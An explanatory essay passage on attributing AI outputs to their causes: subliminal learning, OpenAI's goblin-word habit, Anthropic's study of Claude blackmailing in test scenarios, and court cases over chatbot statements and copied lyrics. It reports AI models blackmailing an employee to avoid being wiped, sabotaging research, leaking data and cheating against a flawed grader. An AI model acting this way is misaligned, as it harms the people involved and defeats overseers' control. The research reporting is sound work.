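The student often names cats. Cloud and colleagues found such effects reliably in OpenAI's models and less consistently in open ones. A judge that looks for affection towards cats would find nothing in these lists, even though the cause is in the data. Simon Schrodi and others found in 2025 that the effect depends on the positions where the teacher chose different digits from those it would have written without the instruction. When they excluded those positions from training, the effect disappeared.

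Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning in open models depends heavily on the training method and the prompt. Before training, Qwen2.5 7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After a rank-32 adapter was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, the rate rose to 50.4% with the system prompt used in training, but only to 12.9% with an empty one. The effect was weaker with much smaller or larger adapters, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. They couldn't check whether the same is true of OpenAI's models because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

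Subliminal learning probably doesn't explain the OLMo 3 results. It usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights, and most of OLMo 3's fine-tuning answers came from other companies' models. Google DeepMind makes a similar argument about Gemini's habits, which passed between two models with different starting weights.

The risk is greater when a company fine-tunes a model on text from an earlier version of that model. If the bank did this, its investigator can replace the old replies with equally warm ones that an unrelated model writes to the same prompts, then repeat the fine-tuning. If the phrase becomes rare, the old replies caused the model to use it, even if nothing in them looked unusual.

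## Two company investigations, step by step

A habit can also pass from one model to the next through text in which people can see it. During 2025 and 2026, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the search for the cause. The month after it came out, Anthropic published an inquiry into why its Claude models had used blackmail in test scenarios.

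### Following the goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company first checked ChatGPT's replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. These counts ruled out a coincidence noticed by a few employees, but they didn't show what had changed, because a launch can bring new system prompts and new users as well as a new model. A word can also become nearly three times as common and still be rare, and OpenAI wasn't alarmed.

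The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the company split the replies by personality setting. When users chose Nerdy, the model got a system prompt that described a playful, nerdy mentor and included an instruction to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so they averaged about 78 times as many mentions per reply as all other replies.

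OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have affected all the settings more evenly. The split narrowed the search to what was special about Nerdy, which could be its prompt, its training or its users, who may talk about fantasy games more than others do. The published parts of the prompt don't mention creatures. A third of the goblin mentions were in replies generated without the prompt, so it couldn't be the whole explanation.

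### How a reward spreads a word

OpenAI next examined the rewards used in reinforcement learning. With help from Codex, its coding agent, it compared outputs the model had written during training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to give outputs containing either word higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets.

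Each comparison used a single task, so the difference can't come from creatures appearing mainly in easy tasks, where every output scores well. But a reply that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and those may have raised its score. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a plain word in the same outputs and scoring them again, but it doesn't report doing so. It also doesn't report the number of datasets or the size of the difference. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21. If creatures had no effect on the scores, outputs with them would still score higher in at least 16 of 21 datasets about one time in 75.

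The word can spread even if something else in the reply raised its score. Suppose a model writes eight replies to one prompt. The one containing "goblin" scores 0.8 and the others score 0.7, so the average is 0.7125. OLMo 3's formula gives the goblin reply an advantage of 0.0875 and each of the others −0.0125. Training then makes the tokens of the goblin reply more likely, including "goblin", because a single score covers the whole reply.

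A reward can only strengthen words that the model already writes sometimes, so it can explain why the model began mentioning goblins more often, but not why it mentioned them in the first place.

### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it didn't explain the third of goblin mentions that appeared without the prompt. OpenAI tracked mentions during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rose by nearly the same proportion. The prompt's wording can't explain either rise, because it stayed the same while the weights changed.

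The same proportional increase can mean very different absolute increases. If the goblin rate tripled from 2 to 6 per 100 Nerdy replies, the same tripling in replies with 78 times fewer goblins would be from about 1 to 3 per 4,000. On a log scale, the prompt and the training would then have separate effects that don't interact.

OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to everything else. A parallel rise could also happen if something else in the same training run, such as another reward, favored creatures everywhere. Ruling this out would require repeating the run without the Nerdy reward, which OpenAI doesn't report doing.

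The goblin experiments by Zhao and colleagues showed that this kind of transfer is possible but not automatic. Habits tended to spread further if the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its usual one. An earlier round of goblin training with no system prompt also made sycophancy that the model later learned under other prompts spread more widely. The average gap between the sycophancy rate under those prompts and the rate under the rest fell from 20.7 percentage points to 7.4.

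Zhao and colleagues' test of reinforcement learning is closer to OpenAI's case. They trained a model on coding problems with a flawed grader, always using the same "programmer" prompt. After training, the model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that prohibited cheating. A reward given under only one prompt can therefore change behavior under others.

### Goblins in the next model

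OpenAI then searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The company describes a loop in which some rewarded replies contain the tic, developers reuse model outputs as fine-tuning examples, and the model becomes more likely to repeat the tic.

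Two product decisions provided a rough test of the prompt's role. After OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI never offered Nerdy with GPT-5.5, yet goblin mentions rose again with that model. The prompt therefore contributed many of the goblin mentions in GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.5 could produce them without it.

OpenAI removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. Because it made both changes, a drop in mentions of goblins in later models won't show which change mattered more. GPT-5.5 had started training too early to benefit, so the company added an instruction against goblins to the developer prompt in Codex. It also published a command that removes the instruction, so anyone can compare Codex's behavior with and without it. That comparison measures how well the instruction suppresses goblins,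 not where they came from.

OpenAI doesn't explain why the Nerdy reward favored creatures. If a language model assigned the scores, as is common for qualities like playfulness, the preference may come from that model's training. OpenAI also acknowledges that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. There is good evidence that the reward made goblins more common, but their original source is still unknown.

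### Three explanations for blackmail

Anthropic investigated AI behavior in fictional scenarios that tempt a model to do something harmful. In one, an AI with the goal of serving American interests reads in a company's emails that an employee is having an affair and plans to wipe the AI. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he dropped the plan. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short public account of the research, reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time.

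Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer technical account, considered three explanations:

- **Bad safety training:** The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless was accidentally encouraging the behavior.
- **A side effect of other training:** Claude had learned the behavior from training for other purposes, such as improving its skills.
- **A gap in safety training:** Claude hadn't learned how to act in such scenarios, so it fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect from an AI in a dramatic story.

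They concluded that the gap between Claude 4's safety training and the scenarios was largely responsible. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats without tools, while in the scenarios the model acts on its own and uses tools.

Anthropic experimented on models that had finished pretraining before it published the scenarios, so the models couldn't have learned to blackmail from them. To test whether safety training was encouraging the behavior, the company ran a small version of its post-training, mostly with safety data, on a smaller model. Misbehavior fell slightly and then leveled off, whereas it should have risen if the safety training had been rewarding it.

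In another test, Kutasov and colleagues changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI wasn't called Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often when it was. This suggests that safety training had affected the Claude character more than other AI characters the model can play, which fits the persona selection view. The test doesn't show where the other characters learned to misbehave, and the researchers don't report the same test for blackmail.

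They then tried to change what the model expected of AIs. They took a base model, trained it on machine-written documents, and fine-tuned it on a small set of ordinary chats. Some of the documents discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Others were stories about well-behaved AIs, and they weren't written to resemble the test scenarios. Training on a large set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

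Finally, the researchers gave several versions of a smaller model further reinforcement learning. All of them became better aligned, including one trained without the documents, and the versions that started out better aligned than the others stayed that way.

### Reasons worked better than refusals

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether more fine-tuning could reduce the misbehavior. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of additional training, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

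| Additional training | Amount | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples that also discuss ethics and values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with ethical discussion | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

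The AI always resisted the temptation in the first two kinds of examples, so the large difference in their effects came from how it explained itself. The result was similar when the researchers used equal numbers of each kind. The quality of the explanations also mattered for the advice data. Misbehavior was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution better.

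A low rate of misbehavior in these scenarios doesn't guarantee good behavior elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on temptations like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike those in its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kinds of safety training.

### From the remedy back to the cause

Fixing a behavior doesn't show where it came from. The documents reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, a change of about 2.1 in log-odds, but they might have had the same effect on a model that had learned blackmail from a badly designed reward.

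The models that didn't get the documents are better evidence about the cause. They had only pretraining and a small amount of chat fine-tuning, yet they resorted to blackmail more than 60% of the time, so the behavior doesn't require extensive reinforcement learning for skills. However, the chats came from Anthropic's own reinforcement learning, so they may have reflected traits of the model that wrote them, just as OpenAI's fine-tuning examples contained mentions of goblins.

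The reinforcement learning experiment is weaker evidence than Kutasov and colleagues suggest. They take the steady improvement as a sign that neither safety training nor other training was the source of the behavior. But they chose tasks that target harmlessness, so the experiment could hardly have revealed a side effect of training for coding or other skills.

Such side effects are possible in other models. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 machine-written records of an AI agent using tools, some of which included harmful steps such as shutting down another agent's program. In a scenario from the same set as the blackmail test, the model leaked confidential information 24.9% of the time, up from 4.6%. With the harmful steps removed from the records, the rate was still 24.6%, and even records that were harmless from the start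 raised it to 15.5%. Blackmail was much rarer but followed a similar, noisier pattern. It rose from 0.6% to 1.7% with the original records and to 2.6% with the filtered ones, but didn't rise with the records that were harmless from the start. Dixit tested one model with one prompt per scenario and didn't use reinforcement learning, so the results don't show that this happened to Claude, only that checking the training data for harmful actions wouldn't be enough to rule it out.

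Anthropic also didn't remove any pretraining documents. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did remove some in *Alignment Pretraining*, using much smaller models. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models and asked each to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. They had written additional pretraining documents about some of the scenarios but not others.

| Pretraining data | Bad choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
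|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

In the covered scenarios, adding good examples reduced bad choices by 36 percentage points, while removing text about AI reduced them by only 14. Using the success of the added examples to estimate how much the original AI text contributed would therefore have greatly overestimated its effect. Stories about evil AIs may not account for all 14 points either, because the filter also removed neutral and favorable text. Guessing would give 50% bad choices, and the model trained on ordinary text did only slightly better. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind.

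After identical post-training, the model trained on more text about misbehaving AIs made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to correct in post-training. Stories about hostile AIs may therefore make a base model behave worse but a finished assistant behave better.

### The dispute over science fiction

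Kutasov and colleagues wrote that Claude had most likely learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction. Anthropic went further on social media, saying the source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) led with that claim.

*Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the research doesn't support a focus on hyperstition, here meaning the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to create it. It notes that teaching Claude to reason about ethical dilemmas worked better than giving it stories about good AIs. In the comments, its author offered two other explanations for the blackmail. Claude may have been imitating stories about people who blackmail each other, encouraged by scenario details that seem to invite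 blackmail, or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive for power. In either case, many positive stories could have overwhelmed the original cause.

One commenter replied that the cause and the best remedy are separate questions, since fine-tuning may be the stronger remedy even if the behavior comes from pretraining. The effect of the stories shows that a model's expectations about AIs can still influence it after fine-tuning. The commenter agreed that the research hadn't proved that stories about misaligned AIs caused the behavior.

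The reply is right that a successful remedy in fine-tuning isn't evidence against a cause in pretraining, but by the same reasoning, the success of Anthropic's documents isn't evidence against a cause in fine-tuning. The research makes a strong case that Claude's safety training had a gap and a reasonable case that expectations from pretraining filled it. It provides little evidence that those expectations came from science fiction rather than from stories about desperate employees.

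### Steps the two inquiries share

Both companies followed roughly the same procedure:

1. Replace anecdotes with a rate, by counting a word in real replies or running fixed scenarios many times.
2. Find a condition that changes the rate, such as the Nerdy setting or a name other than Claude.
3. List the possible sources and look for a result that would count against each one.
4. Examine the training itself, by comparing rewards, measuring the behavior as training proceeds, or training small models on different data.
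5. Apply a remedy, and check for the behavior outside the condition where it first stood out.

An outsider with access to just the finished model can take the first two steps, although only OpenAI knew what share of its traffic came from Nerdy. The later steps require the company's records or the ability to train similar models.

Neither company reports repeating the original training with only the suspected cause removed. To do this, OpenAI would need to retrain its model without the Nerdy reward, and Anthropic would need to pretrain a model without stories about hostile AIs, then give it the same post-training as Claude 4. Each of Tice and colleagues' small models took about 20,000 processor-hours to train, and a model the size of Claude would take far more.

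## Using attribution to assign responsibility

OpenAI and Anthropic investigated their own models, so they didn't have to agree with anyone else about who was to blame. But when an output harms someone, its source can be disputed, because different people are responsible for each part of the system.

| Source | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| The user's messages | The user |
| Standing instructions and retrieved documents | The deployer, although other people may have written the documents |
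| Hidden system messages | The model's developer |
| Fine-tuning | The developer, or a customer who trained the model further |
| Pretraining | The developer, who chose the corpus but didn't write most of it |

Suppose the bank's assistant says "Your feelings are valid" and then promises to refund the customer's ruined holiday, though the bank has no policy of giving such refunds. The bank could blame the customer for asking a leading question, the contractor for fine-tuning the assistant to be warm, or the developer of the base model. Each may have contributed to the promise.

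### Contribution and responsibility

Responsibility depends on duties, control and foreseeability as well as on causes, so a party may be responsible for an output to which it contributed little. If the promise occurred at the same invented rates as the phrase, the customer's leading question would raise the chance of the promise by 48 percentage points, more than the fine-tuning or the counseling documents would. It would still be odd to make her bear the loss, because the bank installed the assistant to answer upset customers and could foresee questions like hers.

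A tribunal can hold a company responsible for what its chatbot says without knowing why the chatbot said it. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission" before ruling against the airline in February 2024. Air Canada had not told the tribunal how the chatbot worked, but the tribunal didn't need to know, because a company has to take reasonable care that the information it gives customers is accurate, whether it comes from a web page or a chatbot.

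The bank's customer could therefore win with only a transcript. Attribution would matter more if the bank then tried to recover the money from the contractor or the developer. The bank would have to show that the promise came from something they had supplied and not from its own system prompt.

### Whose doing were the lyrics?

In copyright cases, the source of the words can determine who is liable. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine songs. According to Euronews (2025), OpenAI argued that its models learn patterns instead of storing texts, and that users were responsible for the lyrics because the chatbot wouldn't produce them without a prompt. A regional court in Munich rejected both arguments in November 2025.

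The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), describes how GEMA's lawyers gathered their evidence. They asked a chatbot for each song's lyrics by title, then for the chorus and the verses. The questions did not contain the lyrics and the chatbot did not search the web, so the lyrics in its answers had to come from the model's weights. Both sides accepted that the lyrics were in the training data.

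Some of the tests used custom assistants with an instruction describing them as experts who know all song lyrics and can reproduce them in full. The instruction may have made the model more likely to recite lyrics, but it didn't contain any of them.

LG München I held that OpenAI was liable because it controlled the copying. Simple questions like GEMA's don't shift that control to the user, but a user can take it over by provoking an output. For example, a user who pastes in a song and asks the model to repeat it has supplied the words herself.

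*GEMA v Suno* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Bristows on a later case, describes the OpenAI ruling as under appeal. In a related case, C-250/25, a Hungarian court asked the EU's highest court whether a chatbot's provider is the one copying a news article when a user's prompt quotes or refers to the article.

### When the prompt contains part of the work

The later case was harder because GEMA's prompts contained much more. Suno sells a music generator that combines a transformer with another kind of network. GEMA's staff and lawyers gave it the full original lyrics, the title and a style such as "Disco, late 70s", and it produced songs with music recognizably similar to the originals. Suno argued that the prompts caused the resemblance, because lyrics fix the number of syllables and the stresses, and therefore much of the rhythm and melody.

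The same Munich court ruled for GEMA on July 31, 2026. LG München I (2026) reasoned that the same lyrics can go with entirely different tunes, keys and tempos, so the prompts did not determine the music. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* translates the court as concluding that the outputs were "attributable to systemic causes", including the training data and the model's architecture. On the day of the ruling, GEMA's law firm noted that the decision was not yet final (Raue, 2026).

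The model probably needed both training on the songs and a prompt that pointed to them to produce these tunes, so almost the whole effect was an interaction between the two. A Shapley calculation would split such an effect equally between the prompt and the training. The court assigned all the responsibility to Suno, which had chosen the training data and designed the model. The court also considered the use foreseeable, because people had posted videos explaining how to make cover versions with Suno.

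Suno also objected to the number of attempts. GEMA had entered 338 prompts for the six songs, including 176 identical ones for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", and for each song it submitted the output that showed the infringement most strikingly. Each prompt produces two recordings, so the "Atemlos" example may have been picked from 352. The court answered that repeating a prompt doesn't steer the model, because the probabilities stay the same, but that changing the prompt step by step can steer it.

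This is correct, but choosing the closest of many outputs still exaggerates how similar a typical one is. That matters more for judging how often users receive similar music than for judging where the music came from, because a long melody is very unlikely to match by chance even in 352 tries. The court considered it often enough if one prompt in 176 produced a similar song, given that the service had about 2.2 million visitors in one month.

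The court refused Suno's request for an expert on whether the model had memorized the songs, partly because Suno had offered no plausible alternative explanation. Suno could have directly tested its argument that lyrics largely determine the tune by giving the model the lyrics of similar songs released after its training data ended. If the argument were right, the outputs should have resembled those songs too.

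### The New York Times and OpenAI

OpenAI made a similar objection in the United States. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, citing examples of GPT-4 continuing articles almost word for word from their openings. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated its prompts by including long excerpts, and later told the court that the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts. The newspaper answered that it had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying.

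The objection combines two issues: where the text came from and how much harm the copying did. A prompt with the first 50 words of an article identifies which article to continue, but it doesn't contain the next 300. If the model reproduces those exactly without access to the web, they almost certainly came from training. But a result that takes thousands of attempts with an excerpt in the prompt is weak evidence of how often ordinary readers use ChatGPT to avoid paying for the newspaper, which affects the amount of harm.

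Logs of real conversations are better evidence of how often a model copies articles in ordinary use. In January 2026 the district judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. If a search of a random sample that size found no copied articles, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 6.7 million conversations, by the same rule that gives an upper limit of 3% after 100 replies with no copies. The search would also have to recognize copies with small changes.

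### European rules on modified models

Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another developer's general-purpose AI model becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. It then takes on a provider's duties under the EU's AI Act, such as documenting the training, but only for its own changes.

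This threshold is easy to apply, but computing power is a poor measure of influence. For a model of a given size, it is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens. For example, OLMo 3's mid-training greatly improved the model's mathematics with relatively few tokens. Another company would have to train the 7-billion-parameter version on about 2 trillion more tokens to cross the threshold. The bank's contractor could completely change the assistant's manner with far less training. The threshold determines who has duties under the AI Act, not who caused an output or must pay for harm.

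The EU's new product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. People can claim compensation for injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for a purely financial loss such as the bank customer's holiday.

The directive has several rules that bear on attribution:

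- **Disclosure:** If a claimant presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- **Presumed defects:** If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- **Technical complexity:** If proof is excessively difficult for technical reasons, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.
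- **Modified products:** A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer, unless it shows that the defect lies in a part its modification didn't affect.

The last rule is hard to apply to a neural network, where fine-tuning may change every weight. It is easier to apply when the fine-tuning is in an adapter, because the contractor can remove the adapter and test the original model with the same prompts. If the harmful output is just as common without the adapter, the contractor has a good defense. If the output is rarer, the adapter contributed, but the original model may have had a weakness that only became visible after fine-tuning.

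These rules also reduce the need to divide responsibility for an output. When two companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from either, and the companies can then argue about how much each contributed.

### Grok and the blame on prompts

Companies sometimes have a reason to blame a prompt, since a prompt is easy to change and blaming it suggests that the model itself is sound. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began mentioning claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts.

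In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk first said Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. A few days later, xAI attributed the problem to a change in the software that supplies the model's input, which it described as independent of the model. For 16 hours, old instructions had made Grok echo the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. xAI said it had used ablation to identify the instructions responsible, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and another to reflect the tone of the post.

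Outsiders could check part of this account by reading the published prompts, where they could see that xAI had recently told Grok not to shy away from well-substantiated politically incorrect claims and then removed that instruction. They could also give the lines xAI blamed to any model they had access to and count the extremist replies.

But they couldn't confirm that the published prompts were the ones Grok had received. The lines xAI blamed differed from the published line, so the public file may not have contained the whole prompt. They also couldn't rerun the conversations with the same software and model version, or find out who had made the change in May.

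Even if xAI's account is accurate, it doesn't show that training played no part. Many models could be told to match a post's tone without praising Hitler. If other models given the same prompt and posts rarely praised him, Grok's training would be part of the cause. Whether training contributed matters little for responsibility, because xAI controlled both the prompt and the training. It matters more for the remedy, because a model that praises Hitler after a few careless lines in its prompt could do so again under a different prompt.

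### What each party can establish

A user can repeat her own prompt, remove parts of it and show how often the output appears, but she can't rule out a hidden instruction. A deployer can test its system prompt and documents, and run them on a different model. A customer who fine-tuned a model can compare it with the version it started from. Usually only the developer can trace a behavior to the model's original training data and rewards. All of them depend on records kept from the start.

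| Record | What it helps establish | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| The complete prompt, with hidden messages, retrieved documents, settings and model version | Whether the output depended on the prompt | Deployer and developer, each perhaps with only a part |
| Checkpoints from before and after each stage | Which stage changed the behavior | Whoever ran the training |
| Snapshots of the training data, with its order | Whether a text was in the data, and what happens without it | Whoever ran the training |
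| Reward definitions, graders and scored outputs | Whether reinforcement learning encouraged the behavior | Developer |

Prompt logs have already affected one case. Suno told LG München I that GEMA had provoked the outputs with thousands of complex prompts. The log showed 3,779 prompts, but the court found that only 338 concerned the songs in dispute and called Suno's description "simply false". Claimants also need records. Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* points out that enforcing the ruling against OpenAI will require proof of specific prompts. A screenshot may not be enough, because it doesn't show hidden messages and may not show the model version.

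A developer may withdraw a model before a case about it is heard. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from its chatbot in Germany in April 2025, five months before the hearing in the GEMA case, so by then nobody could repeat those tests in the chatbot itself. Developers could keep retired models available to courts and record a cryptographic fingerprint of each checkpoint and dataset when they create it. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so a court could later use it to check that the company has handed over the original.

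Reward definitions are easy to overlook because they aren't part of the training data. OpenAI could connect the mentions of goblins to the Nerdy personality because it still had the reward and the outputs that the reward had scored. An auditor with only the fine-tuning examples would have found many mentions of goblins but not the reward that encouraged them.

Keeping complete logs reduces users' privacy. In May 2025, the court in the New York Times case ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would normally have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected, and the obligation to save new conversations ended that September. Deployers could reduce the privacy problem by deleting complete logs after a limited time unless someone has complained about them.

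### Choosing the method that helps your side

In the invented bank example, each party can defend itself by citing the correct number for what its factor adds on its own. That is 2 points for the developer's counseling documents, 4 for the contractor's warm fine-tuning and 8 for the customer's question. Each party can also blame the others by citing the effect of removing their factors, one at a time, from the full set (30, 40 and 48 points). All six numbers come from the same eight rates.

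Attribution methods often disagree, which gives an investigator many more choices. As Schoenegger and Roth point out, even one set of gradient-based scores allows several valid rankings. An investigator can rank documents by the size of their scores, or list only those that made the output more likely. Suppose each method has a 5% chance of clearing a company by luck, and the methods' errors are independent. A company that tried four methods would have about a 19% chance of at least one favorable result, and a company that tried 12 would have about a 46% chance.

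Schoenegger and Roth also found that the pattern of agreement between methods depended on the task but was stable across models. A company might therefore test the methods on an open model, learn which kind tends to favor its side, and then run only one method of that kind on the model in dispute. It could truthfully report that it had used a single method.

A court or regulator could make this harder by having both sides agree on the methods, comparison and number of runs before anyone sees a result. It could also require more than one type of method and disclosure of every analysis either side ran. However, companies may respond to a disclosure rule by not investigating, since an internal study that traces a harmful output to their own training would help the claimant. The directive's presumption of a defect may offset this only partly, because it applies to evidence a company withholds,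 not to studies it never ran.

### Attribution scores as evidence

The best argument for admitting attribution scores as evidence is that the alternatives are often unavailable. Nobody will retrain a large commercial model for an ordinary lawsuit. Refusing all estimates would favor the developer, which has the data and can reply that the claimant hasn't proved where the output came from. Courts also accept uncertain estimates in other areas, such as the likelihood that a chemical caused an illness. A score doesn't have to be exact to help show that one source is more likely than another.

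The case against using attribution scores to assign responsibility is that a high score may not correspond to an effect. In Rosser and Lee's study, removing the highest-ranked 10% of examples usually changed the behaviors no more than removing random ones. Scores can also be misread. A judge who hears that fine-tuning made up 10% of a response could easily conclude that the company that fine-tuned the model owes 10% of the damages, but the percentage compares the sizes of internal changes, not their effects.

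US federal courts assess scientific evidence partly by asking whether others can test the method, whether it has a known error rate and whether experts generally accept it. Influence functions can be tested, at least on small models. But their accuracy varies with the model, the learning rate and the kind of behavior, so an error rate from one published experiment may not apply to the model in dispute. The other side also can't check the calculation without the weights and the training data.

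An expert could estimate the method's error rate for the case at hand by fine-tuning copies of the disputed model on data with a planted cause and measuring how often the method finds it. She could then report that rate alongside the attribution scores. The planted cause should resemble the suspected one, since a method that finds examples of reckless financial advice may miss a diffuse habit such as sympathy.

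Attribution scores are more useful for deciding what to test than as proof. If they point to a few hundred of the contractor's examples, the expert can repeat the fine-tuning without them, repeat it with randomly chosen examples removed as a control, and count the promised refunds. This takes far less computation than pretraining, and a judge can understand the result without knowing how the scores are calculated. For pretraining documents, where such a test may be impossible, a court should give scores little weight unless other evidence supports them, such as a long and distinctive passage that the model reproduces without seeing it in the prompt. The Munich court had that kind of evidence for the lyrics, but a short, common phrase like "Your feelings are valid" would not be enough.
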